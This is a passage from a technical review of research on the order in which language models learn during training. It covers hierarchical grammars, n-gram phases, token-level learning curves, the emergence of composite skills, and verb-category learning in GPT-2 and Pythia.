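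Parley trained transformers to predict only the last token of each sentence and tested them on sentences in which every expansion had three parts. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences had this shape, and the grammar can produce more than $10^{16}$ such sentences, so the models could not succeed by memorisation.

The loss fell in steps, and the plateaus between them matched the losses Parley calculated for an ideal predictor that knows only part of the grammar.

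On the first plateau, the model uses only the two preceding tokens. It cannot tell whether the last three tokens form one group or whether only the last two do, with the token before them belonging to something else. If $f$ is the fraction of possible groups that the grammar allows, the loss in nats is roughly

$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2.$$

The second term is the extra loss from not knowing which grouping is right. With $f = 1/4$, it is about 0.52 nats. The model removes this loss when it learns to recognise the three tokens before the final group. Two complete groups of three in a row make it very likely that the final group is also a group of three.

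For the later plateaus, Parley used the inside–outside algorithm, which gives the best possible predictions for this kind of grammar. The inside pass works up from the tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of text. The outside pass works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out readings that don't fit. Parley gave the algorithm the true rules for the lower levels and uninformative averages for the levels above, to simulate a predictor that has learned only the lower levels.

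Two models with equal loss may represent text differently, so the match with the plateaus does not prove that the transformer has learned the corresponding hidden symbols. Parley therefore trained probes on a checkpoint from each stage to look for the symbols that the next improvement should require.

| Stage | Training step of checkpoint | Text that helps prediction | Hidden symbol that the stage requires |
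|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | the two preceding tokens | none |
| 1b | 16,384 | the same two, with the group before them settling the ambiguity | parent of tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | the final nine-token section | parent of tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | the whole sentence | symbol above tokens 1–9 |

Probes could decode each symbol by the stage that required it. This alone doesn't show that the model used the symbols, but the loss also fell to the level expected of a predictor that uses them. Together, these results are strong evidence that the model learned the lower levels of the tree before the higher ones.

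The computation also spread to more layers during training. At first, only the first few layers contributed to the prediction. By the end, the most abstract symbols were readable from the middle layer onwards, and the second half of the network refined the prediction. In this model, abstraction across layers was therefore connected to abstraction over training, although the two are separate questions in general.

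The study covers one grammar and only last-token prediction. It also cannot separate abstraction from signal strength, because correlations are weaker at the grammar's higher levels. Strength also matters within a level. Each symbol has eight times as many three-part rules as two-part rules, so each three-part rule is rarer and its correlations are weaker. Parley expects transformers to need more data for the three-part rules, although they are no more abstract. The frequency account can therefore explain these results as well as the staged account can.

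A sharper test would use a language whose higher levels have fewer rules, and therefore stronger signals, than its lower ones. If signal strength determines the learning order, the model should learn each higher level almost as soon as it learns the symbols that level depends on, with no long plateau in between.

### Sharp steps that add up to a smooth curve

The loss of a real language model usually falls without visible steps. The quantization model explains this by assuming that models learn many separate skills at different times. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026), Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues derive separate learning thresholds from the noise in the data instead of assuming them.

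Their task is to predict a number from $d$ random inputs. The number depends on many hidden features, each of which is a polynomial of degree $q$ in the inputs. The features contribute unequally: the $i$-th has strength $a_i$, which is proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$. The researchers' algorithm searches for directions in the data that stand out from the noise. They prove that when $d$ is large, it finds the $i$-th feature only once the number of examples reaches about

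$$n_i \approx \frac{d^q}{a_i^2}.$$

The remaining error is roughly the sum of $a_i^2$ over the features not yet found. With $\gamma = 1$, the thresholds and the remaining error follow the same pattern as in the quantization model with $\alpha = 1$, so the tenth feature again takes 100 times as many examples as the first. Each feature appears suddenly, but with many features the total error falls smoothly, in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. In the researchers' experiments, which had a limited number of inputs, the individual features also appeared more gradually.

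The hidden features are all at the same level and differ only in strength, so the order of learning has nothing to do with abstraction, as in Michaud and colleagues' puzzle task.

In the mathematical model, methods that exploit hierarchy do need fewer examples. With $d = 100$ and $q = 2$, such a method starts to find features at around 10,000 examples, whereas standard shallow methods need more than about 100 million. The result applies to a specially designed algorithm, random numerical inputs and squared error, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it operates in language models.

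### Learning every subgrammar at once

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, found a different pattern. They divide a grammar into subgrammars, each of which contains everything that can grow from a particular hidden symbol. The rules for noun phrases, for instance, would be a subgrammar of English. They prove that a model's excess loss is a sum of separate contributions:

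$$L - H = \sum_i D_i$$

Here $L$ is the loss per string, $H$ is the irreducible loss, and $D_i$ is the excess loss on the parts of the text that belong to subgrammar $i$. Each $D_i$ can be divided in the same way into contributions from smaller subgrammars.

Many combinations of contributions have the same sum, which puts the earlier objection to the loss claim in exact form.

Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers on several grammars and found that each subgrammar's contribution to the loss fell at the same time as the others. In some of the grammars, the subgrammars were side by side, so none was more abstract than the others and the order claim predicts no order. But the contributions also fell together in a grammar with a chain of nested subgrammars. This counts against a strict form of the order claim, in which a model masters a lower level before it makes progress on a higher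 one. A looser form, in which the lower levels only improve faster, could still hold.

Schulz and colleagues note two differences between their experiments and Cagnetta and Wyart's. Their grammars can be recursive (a symbol can occur inside its own expansion), and their models predict every token, not only the last. The second difference probably matters a great deal. A model that predicts every token gets feedback on the tokens within each subgrammar from the start, while one that predicts only the last token can learn about distant structure only through weak correlations. Language models predict every token, so in this respect they are more like the models that learned in parallel.

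The grammars, unlike those of natural languages, were tiny compared with the networks, which may have had room to learn everything without interference. Schulz and colleagues show that gradient descent learns the subgrammars in parallel if improving at one never makes the model worse at another. They believe their models meet this condition but have not tested it. They also note that it is possible to construct cases where a model learns the subgrammars one by one.

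They then imposed an order by training some models on a single subgrammar before the whole grammar. This sometimes lowered the final loss in two-layer models, but not in four-layer models. Pretraining on the subgrammar also made separately trained models more alike internally. For two-layer models trained on a grammar resembling Python, the similarity of attention activity between random seeds rose from 0.249 to 0.303 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order in which a model learns can therefore affect its representations, even if the model would not follow that order on its own.

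Recursion is another reason not to infer from a low loss that a model has learned a general rule. Schulz and colleagues trained a transformer on nested brackets until its average loss was very low. Its error stayed low when they made the context longer without nesting it more deeply, but grew with deeper nesting, although the correct next-token probabilities were the same in both cases. Deep nesting is rare in text from that grammar, so the failure hardly affects the average loss.

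They found a similar weakness in an informal test of GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. It solved all five long arithmetic expressions without deep nesting, but only two of the five nested seven levels deep. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that works through a problem before answering, solved them all, possibly with a calculator.

### From grammars to natural language

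The random hierarchy model uses all of a symbol's rules equally often, whereas in English a few words and constructions make up most of what people write. Cagnetta and colleagues suggested when they introduced the model that uneven frequencies might lead to several characteristic training-set sizes. Their argument about signal and noise implies that a group of tokens that occurs 64 times less often should need about 64 times as much data. If each level up multiplies the requirement by 8, a group that rare at the lowest level would need as much data as an ordinary group two levels higher. So even if a model learned each construction from the bottom up, it could learn a common sentence pattern before a rare idiom.

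It is also uncertain how closely English resembles text generated from a tree. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What's in a Tree?* by building models called tree-grams. Like an n-gram model, a tree-gram predicts each token from a limited number of preceding ones, but it first combines neighbouring tokens into hidden nodes, then combines those nodes, and so on. It learns from the data what the nodes represent. With a context window of 32 tokens, the tree has five levels.

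The researchers trained tree-grams on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. With windows of up to about eight tokens, the tree-grams predicted the next token as well as seems possible from that much context. They also did better than shallow transformers of the same size. With longer windows, they did worse than deep transformers. Some tree-grams had many tree shapes available, and removing up to 95% of those shapes barely affected their predictions.

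So a few simple trees are enough to capture most short-range patterns in these stories. The hidden nodes may not correspond to noun phrases or clauses, though, and a transformer may not use a tree to make the same predictions. The weaker results at long range might reflect a limit of trees, but Das and colleagues think that poor optimisation could also explain them. Since they compared trained models, their results do not show the order in which a model learns short and long patterns.

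The best evidence on that order in real text comes from the scaling laws that Cagnetta and colleagues derived in 2026 from the statistics of language. Their formula has two exponents. The first, $\beta$, describes how correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and they measured it by counting pairs of tokens. The second, $\gamma$, describes how loss falls as the context gets longer, and they measured it from the losses of well-trained models at different context lengths. Several architectures gave similar values of $\gamma$, which suggests that it depends on the text rather than the model.

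| Text | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Predicted scaling exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | Data needed to double the usable context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 3.4 times as much |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 3.7 times as much |

With these exponents, ten times as much data should lower the reducible loss by about 35% on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. The measured curves were consistent with the predictions over most of the range tested.

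A stronger test is to examine each context length separately. The theory implies that the loss at every context length $n$ follows the same curve, but reaches each point on it after an amount of data proportional to $n^{2\beta}$, so longer contexts need more data. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves accordingly, they coincided almost exactly. At context lengths of up to 12 tokens, the loss also approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as it should if models quickly learn to use whatever context is within reach.

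These models predicted every token, so the gradual extension of context cannot result from training on the last token alone. In this respect, the pattern in natural text is closer to that in Parley's grammar than to that in Schulz and colleagues' experiments, but natural text showed no plateaus, unlike Parley's grammar. The derivation needs only the two exponents and does not use a tree. A hidden hierarchy could produce those exponents, but other kinds of structure might too.

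The tests cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models can use more than 100,000 tokens. Each point on the curves also comes from a separate model trained on a different amount of text, so the finding that longer contexts need more data doesn't establish that a single model learns to use them later in training. Scheibner and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, since they saw the loss at short contexts settle well before the loss at long ones within a single training run.

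## Whether language models learn simple word statistics first

Models need more data to learn to use longer contexts. Unigram and bigram statistics, which need at most one word of context, belong to the lower levels of Branwen's list. If the staged account is right about those levels, a model's predictions should first resemble a unigram model's, then a bigram model's, and only later depend on anything more abstract. The first part of this sequence does appear in checkpoints of models trained on ordinary text, but some grammar and meaning also develop surprisingly early.

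### Text with nothing but word statistics

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the Pythia models on gibberish that matches real text only in its simplest statistics. They counted how often each token and each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in the Pile, the models' training corpus. They then generated unigram text by drawing each token at random according to its overall frequency, and bigram text by drawing each token according to how often it follows the one before.

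Since the researchers know how they generated the text, they also know the lowest possible loss on it. A model's loss on text from an $n$-gram generator is

$$L_n = H_n + D_n.$$

Here $H_n$ is the irreducible loss, which is 2.89 bits per byte for unigram text and 2.04 for bigram text. $D_n$ is never negative and measures how far the model's predictions on that text are from the generator's probabilities. When $L_n$ falls, the model is behaving more like an $n$-gram model.

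Pythia models of all sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, reached a low point in loss on both unigram and bigram text between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of training, with the low point for unigram text coming first. The loss then rose until about step 1,024 because the models had begun to use longer patterns, which are misleading in such text. For example, after "President of the", a bigram generator may produce any word that often follows "the", but a model that has learned the longer phrase gives "United" a high probability and is usually wrong. The loss curves varied very little across random seeds.

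Later in training, the loss on this text fell again, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text in its context. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was the same at every position in a sequence. After step 8,000, its loss on bigram text was lower at later positions, as one would expect if the model were inferring the sequence's statistics from earlier tokens.

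In the smaller models, the loss seemed to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features displace the early statistics and that larger models have enough capacity to keep both. They did not test this explanation.

### The same phases in different kinds of model

A model might treat gibberish differently from real sentences, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) used about 78,000 words in natural sentences that were not in the models' training data. It covers more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that are not transformers.

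For each checkpoint, they tried to reproduce the log-probabilities the model gave these words, using a weighted sum of three simple measures. The first was the word's overall frequency, and the second was its 5-gram probability, which depends on the four preceding words. The third was how similar the word's meaning was to its context, which they calculated from an older set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context.

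The weights changed in the same way in every model. At first, the weight on word frequency rose sharply and the weight on similarity rose with it, while the 5-gram weight fell slightly below zero. The frequency weight then dropped as the 5-gram weight climbed. Finally, the weights began to stabilise. When Michaelov and colleagues compared the models with n-grams of each length separately, the resemblance peaked first for unigrams and then for longer and longer n-grams.

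The three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability when the influence of word frequency peaked. That share then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above 50% to the end of training. The largest models were by then already outperforming smaller ones on standard tests, so Michaelov and colleagues think the largest models' predictions probably reflect more complex cues that the three measures don't capture.

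The 50% figure measures how similar a finished model's predictions are to those of an n-gram model, which is a table of word counts. It doesn't show that at least half of the network works like such a table. Both predict the same language, so their predictions will overlap even if the network uses grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for instance, the table and the grammar both favour "the" after "to".

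The timing of the phases was less consistent than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through them in fewer steps than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models took more steps than the smaller. Architecture made little difference. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model of similar size on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards their log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher. This suggests that the phases come mainly from the task of predicting text. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

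### Learning curves of single tokens

Averages over thousands of words can hide what happens to individual words. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and measured its loss on a million individual tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints per run.

They also had the models continue short passages. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 the models usually wrote coherent sentences, and by the end of training, at step one million, they could write several in a row. The sampling method strongly favoured likely tokens, which exaggerates the early repetition, but the order in which the models progressed, from common tokens to short phrases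 to coherent sentences, agrees with the other studies.

Chang and colleagues smoothed each token's loss curve and counted the token as learned when the curve first passed the halfway point between the level of random guessing and its minimum. They measured forgetting by adding up the rises in the smoothed curve, and late instability by how much the loss fluctuated in the last quarter of training. They tested how well six properties of the text predict these quantities. The table gives the percentage of variation explained.

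| | When learned | Final loss | Late instability | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency alone | 76.3 | 26.8 | 24.8 | 8.3 |
| Added by 5-gram probability | 0.1 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |
| All six properties | 78.1 | 61.2 | 31.5 | 27.2 |

Models learn frequent tokens earlier and more stably, and forget them less. They also learn tokens more stably and forget them less when the four preceding tokens make them likely. The other four properties, including context length and part of speech, explain little beyond these two. Models reach a slightly lower loss on tokens with more text before them, but learn them a little later and less stably.

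The 76.3% is weaker support for the frequency account than it looks, because part of it follows from how Chang and colleagues define learning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all tokens and the model's loss on one particular "the" eventually falls to 1 bit. That token counts as learned once its loss passes the halfway point, 8.3 bits. A model that predicts from overall word frequencies alone already has a loss of 4.3 bits on it, so it passes the halfway point before using any context. A rare word cannot pass its halfway point this way. The result therefore shows that models learn word frequencies early, but it is much weaker evidence about when they learn to predict a word from its context.

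The definition can also make a failure to learn look like early learning. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were in both the least likely 1% by 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% to be learned. For 96% of them, the loss never fell more than 5% below the level of random guessing. For most, the loss reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially.

Forgetting is often temporary. Among 269 tokens with a lot of forgetting but a very low final loss, 92% had a sudden rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits from which the model later recovered. A rise also does not always mean that the model has got worse. If a text continues in an unlikely way, a better model may give that continuation a lower probability. This is one reason the loss on a single token is an unreliable guide to what a model has learned.

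The curves were very similar between runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The runs had different starting weights and text orders, so chance cannot explain most of the sudden changes. Chang and colleagues infer that some things become learnable only after the model has learned others, which would support the claim about learning order.

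That inference is plausible, but the deep linear networks described earlier suggest another explanation. In those networks, a weak pattern can seem to appear suddenly, at about the same time in every run, without depending on any earlier pattern.

### When grammar appears

The first studies of when language models learn grammar used masked models, which fill in hidden tokens. Chang and Bergen report that these models learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of training. Masked models can also learn syntax from little text. One with 8 million parameters, trained on only 30 million words of speech to children, did about as well on syntax as standard models with more than ten times as many parameters and a thousand times as much data.

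In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) followed the masked model RoBERTa through training. It acquired linguistic knowledge quickly and facts and common sense more slowly, but it did not reliably acquire reasoning abilities. This is close to the order in Branwen's list. But frequency could produce the same order, because nearly every sentence gives a model practice in grammar, while a particular fact may appear in only a few documents.

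These results concern when a model has largely learned grammar, which may be long after it starts learning it. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Evanson and colleagues in which scores on most syntactic tests rose from the start of training and different abilities improved at the same time.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for the start of this process inside the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. They used probes to find the directions in the models' vectors that encode a property such as part of speech. Then they measured how much of the loss gradient lies along those directions, which indicates how strongly the loss would respond to small changes there.

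To compute their score, they divide this share by the share that random directions would capture, take the base-2 logarithm, and subtract the same quantity for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels. For example, if the part-of-speech directions capture eight times as much of the gradient as random ones and the control directions capture twice as much, the score is $\log_2 8 - \log_2 2 = 2$. They subtract the control's value because a probe can succeed by memorising a label for each word.

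In the larger model, the scores for grammatical categories, names of people and places, and broad classes of noun and verb meaning mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. This is almost exactly when Belrose and colleagues saw Pythia models approach and then move away from unigram and bigram predictions, so the loss seems sensitive to coarse grammar and meaning while the models are still learning simple word statistics. The scores usually peaked when the probes were improving fastest or earlier, which fits van der Wal and colleagues' finding that most linguistic information becomes available between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

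This counts against a strict sequence in which word statistics come first, then grammar, then meaning. The similarity measure Michaelov and colleagues used also began to matter in their first phase, even after they accounted for word frequency and 5-gram probability. Branwen's list is partly consistent with this, since it places loose associations between words before word order. And the categories Wang and colleagues tested are fairly shallow, because the word itself and its neighbours often make clear whether a noun refers to a food or a person. The score for a word's depth in the sentence tree, a better test of abstraction, peaked early but kept fluctuating later in training.

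### Longer context, but also rarer patterns

It is well established that language models learn word statistics in order from unigrams to 5-grams, but this order describes how much context they use. In other respects, a 5-gram is hardly more abstract than a bigram. A table of 5-gram counts lists longer strings, but it doesn't represent nouns, clauses or topics. 5-grams are also less general. Knowing that "day" often follows "the end of the" helps with one phrase, whereas knowing which words tend to follow "the" helps throughout the language. If "more abstract" means more general, going from bigrams to 5-grams could even be a move towards less abstraction.

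The frequency account predicts the same order. A short run of tokens is always at least as common as a longer run that contains it, because every occurrence of the longer run includes the shorter one, and it is usually much more common. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible runs of five, and nearly all of those five-token runs never occur. Bigrams should also be easier to learn, because a transformer can predict the next token from the current one alone, without combining information from several positions.

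The two explanations predict different learning orders for common long phrases and rare short ones. "At the end of the" probably occurs far more often than "lantern maker". A model should learn "lantern maker" first if context length decides the order, and "at the end of the" first if frequency does. The regression by Chang and colleagues does not show which explanation is right, because 5-gram probability measures how likely a token is after the preceding four, not how often all five occur together. Even a very rare phrase can have a high 5-gram probability if its last word is predictable from the words before it.

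### What happens to the early statistics

Models retain word frequencies as they move to the next of Branwen's levels, although the levels can give the impression that a model leaves each one behind. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that trained models store token frequencies along a single direction in the space of their final vectors. The direction was present in every model family they examined, including Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. In the Pythia models, it formed mostly within the first few hundred training steps, when the models' predictions were close to unigram predictions.

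The researchers split each final vector into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. The model's probability for a token $w$ in context $c$ is then approximately

$$q(w\mid c) \propto p(w)^{\lambda}\, M_c(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the token's overall frequency, $M_c(w)$ is the contribution of the context, and $\lambda$ indicates how much the model relies on frequency. Suppose that one token is 1,000 times as common as another. This part of the formula favours the common token by a factor of 1,000 if $\lambda$ is 1, by about 32 if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and not at all if $\lambda$ is 0.

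In Llama models reading Wikipedia articles, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the context became more informative. When the researchers switched to a different article partway through, $\lambda$ jumped and then fell again. When they shuffled the tokens of a passage, it stayed high throughout in a 1-billion-parameter model. When they lowered $\lambda$ in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its score on math word problems improved, and when they raised $\lambda$, the score got worse. So the model uses the frequencies as well as storing them.

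This helps reconcile two findings about model size. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models moved further from unigram predictions than smaller ones on real sentences, but on Belrose and colleagues' artificial text, larger models were better at keeping or regaining a low loss. Both findings make sense if a large model retains the token frequencies but relies on them mainly when the context provides little other information. Larger Llama models tended to have a lower $\lambda$ once they had plenty of context, and in the 70-billion-parameter model it became negative, which makes common tokens less likely than the context alone would suggest.

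Michaelov and colleagues found that fully trained models still give common words too much probability relative to their 5-gram probability. The measure itself could explain part of this, because counts of rare five-word sequences are unreliable, so even an ideal predictor would give some weight to a word's overall frequency. The evidence for bigrams is more mixed. They cite later work by Chang and Bergen, who found that the parts of a transformer that make bigram predictions persist throughout training but seem to become less effective and less distinct in its later stages.

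## Whether composite skills follow their parts, and general categories follow single cases

The order from unigrams to 5-grams covers only the bottom of Branwen's list. Testing the claim about learning order higher up the list requires a definition of "abstract" that applies to reasoning or grammatical categories. If a skill counts as more abstract than the skills it combines, the evidence mostly agrees with the claim, although much of the agreement may come from how researchers score the tests. The evidence goes against the claim when "abstract" means that a category is more abstract than its members.

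### The order of 91 tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that skills emerge during training in an order that is stable across models, and that composite skills emerge after the skills they combine. To test this "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis", they wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a random string, changing "run" to "running", translating single words and naming a country's capital. An answer counts only if it is exactly right.

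They gave these tasks to checkpoints of open models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task's emergence time is the first checkpoint where a model's score passes a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

Copying emerged first. Simple string operations such as changing case came next, along with finding facts in a passage and working out what pronouns refer to in simple cases. Logic and world knowledge followed, then multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning.

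This order looks much like Branwen's list, except for pronouns. He put plurals early and consistent pronouns much later, but the models could identify who "she" referred to in "Alice told Bob that she would be late" before they could turn "child" into "children". The comparison is not quite fair to Branwen, because a model may use plurals correctly in running text long before it can produce one on request. The tests measure when a model can do a task from a prompt, which may be well after it first represents what the task requires.

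Liu and colleagues compared models using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average over 45 pairs of models was 0.81. The correlation was lowest, at 0.64, between the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia model, and reached 0.93 within the OLMo family. It was 0.87 between Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code. It is unclear whether this similarity counts against the frequency account, because nobody measured how often each skill was useful in the two mixtures.

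### How scoring affects the agreement

Agreement between models depends heavily on the definition of emergence. When Liu and colleagues compared nine models, they also tried relative thresholds, which a model passes when it reaches a given fraction of its own best score on a task.

| Threshold | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
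| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are more meaningful than relative ones. If a weak model never gets more than 10% of arithmetic problems right, it reaches half its best score at 5%, when it can hardly do arithmetic. That is a good reason not to rely on relative thresholds alone. But with a fixed threshold, the result also depends on how hard the task is, not just how early the model learns it. With a fixed threshold above 75%, a model whose score climbs to 75% early in training and stays there counts as never having learned the task.

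Tasks that never reach the threshold are a further problem because they all get the same emergence time, just after the end of training. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks are too hard for both of two models, and that the models learn the other 70 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.65, because both fail the same 30 tasks. With a relative threshold, nearly every task emerges at some point, so this source of agreement mostly disappears, which may explain part of the drop in the table. The average correlation is still about 0.5, so the models probably learn the tasks in a partly similar order.

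The checkpoints are also too far apart to show what happens early in training. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model, from up to the first trillion tokens. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. A Pythia model reaches step 10,000 after about 21 billion tokens, and by then most of the linguistic information probes can find is already available. The study therefore starts roughly where the evidence on word statistics and basic grammar ends. It also can't show which of two skills came first if both emerge between the same two checkpoints.

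### Composite tasks and their parts

In one composite task, a model must turn "run" into "RUNNING". The parts are forming "running" from "run" and changing lower case to upper case. Liu and colleagues made all 38 composites by chaining such operations, so they know which parts each one should need.

In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite emerged no earlier than either part. In 19 cases it emerged before one part (a weak inversion), and in 3 before both (a strong inversion). *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites the study as showing that component tasks precede composite ones, but this is a tendency with many exceptions.

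It may also be weaker than 71% suggests. "No earlier than" includes ties, and a composite that a model never learns counts as following its parts. Twelve of the 38 composites end with spelling a word backwards, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "gninnur", and models usually scored zero on these throughout training. If such tasks make up the same share of the 76 cases, they account for about 24 of the 54 agreements. The expected order then held in about 30 of the other 52 cases.

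Some of the exceptions may be equally misleading. All three strong inversions involve naming a first letter. In the simple task, the model has to name the first letter of a sentence such as "the cat went up the tree", but in the composites it has to name the first letter of a single word. The simple task may therefore have been harder than the step it was meant to test.

Even if every composite skill emerged after its parts, that would prove less than it seems to, because a model can hardly solve a composite task without being able to do what the task requires. Suppose a skill counts as emerged at 80% accuracy, and a composite task needs two steps that the model improves at equally, with independent errors. When the model gets each step right 80% of the time, both parts have emerged, but it solves the composite only 64% of the time. The composite reaches 80% when each step is at about 89%.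 It therefore emerges later even though the model has only become more reliable, as in Lambert's explanation of what a lower loss brings.

Some evidence suggests that combining skills does take more than having each one. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models on two-step tasks, such as going from a film to its director's year of birth. If only errors on the individual steps mattered, a model that could do each step separately should nearly always have succeeded on the whole task. Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of such examples, depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

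But a task that looks composite to a researcher may be a single association for the model. Khandelwal and Pavlick converted the model's intermediate vectors into words to look for the answer to the first step. When Llama 3 3B gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly partway through the network, but they found no trace of the director when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. If a model goes straight from film to year, it doesn't need to learn the supposed parts first.

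Experiments could test more directly whether one skill depends on another. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which one skill depends on another if training on the second reduces the data needed to learn the first. Applying that definition to ordinary training would show whether the parts help a model learn the composite, which can't be determined from the order of emergence alone.

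### Predicting learning curves from task vectors

Liu and colleagues also looked for the order inside the models. For each task, they took a model's internal vectors at the position just before it answers, kept only the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged them. The result, a function vector, summarises what the model is doing in that task. They then left out one composite task at a time and estimated its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks:

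$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(t)$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the model's score on task $i$ at point $t$ in training, and $\hat a_c(t)$ is the estimated score on the composite. The weights $w_i$ depend only on how similar the tasks' function vectors are and stay the same throughout training.

The researchers tested 26 composites after dropping tasks whose scores hardly changed. The squared correlation between the estimated and real curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it was 0.99 for turning "bonjour" into "HELLO" but 0.51 for turning "hello" into "BONJOUR".

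The average error is more informative than the correlation. Most learning curves rise, so almost any two will correlate, and a correlation doesn't show whether the estimated scores are too high or too low. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points when both simple and composite tasks were available for the estimate. With simple tasks only, it grew for every model, by 13.5 points on average, while the squared correlation fell less consistently and rose for two models. So results on simple tasks can be used to estimate roughly when a model gets better at a composite task, but not how good it gets. Composite tasks seem to share a difficulty that their parts lack, which fits Khandelwal and Pavlick's finding that models often fail to combine steps they can do separately.

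The method also cannot predict a skill that a model does not yet have, because computing a function vector requires correct answers from the model. Researchers can use it to reconstruct how a model learned a composite task.

### Categories before individual verbs

A category can be more abstract than its members without being a combination of skills. Researchers who study child language disagree about whether children learn the general category or the single cases first. On the exemplar-first view, learning moves from concrete to abstract, as children store examples they have heard and gradually generalise from them. On the abstraction-first view, children form general categories early and later learn how particular words are used.

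In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested which view better describes GPT-2 small. They used 450 checkpoints from 400,000 training steps and checked the results on three random seeds.

The first experiment compared classes of verbs that take the same preposition. It used 35 verbs of giving and 36 verbs of motion, all followed by "to". After "gave away free burritos to the", the next word is likely to be a recipient, such as "public". After "goes to the", it is more likely to be a place, such as "airport". A second comparison used verbs followed by "with", 16 like "speak" and "meet" and 16 like "spray" and "load".

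For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-token probabilities over real sentences that contained it. They then compared the averages $A$ and $B$ for every two verbs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS}(A\,\|\,B) = \tfrac12 D(A\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(B\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(A+B)$$

Here $D(A\,\|\,M)$ is the extra loss from predicting with $M$ when the true probabilities are $A$. The divergence is zero if the model makes the same predictions after both verbs. If the model learned verbs one by one, its predictions should have started to differ between "give" and "sell" before they differed between verbs of giving as a group and verbs of motion. If it learned categories first, its predictions should have differed between the two groups while they were still similar within each group.

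Giving and motion verbs split into groups 50 steps before the verbs within each group began to differ. For the "with" verbs, both changes began at the same time. The difference between groups was largest at step 3,000 for the giving and motion verbs and at step 1,000 for the "with" verbs, while differences within each group kept growing until the end of training.

A lead of 50 steps is small, and the measures may not be equally sensitive. The test for groups pools dozens of comparisons for each verb, so it can detect slight but systematic differences, whereas the measure for single verbs is an average that has to rise noticeably. It is safer to conclude only that patterns specific to individual verbs never appeared before patterns shared by a group. That still contradicts a simple progression from examples to categories.

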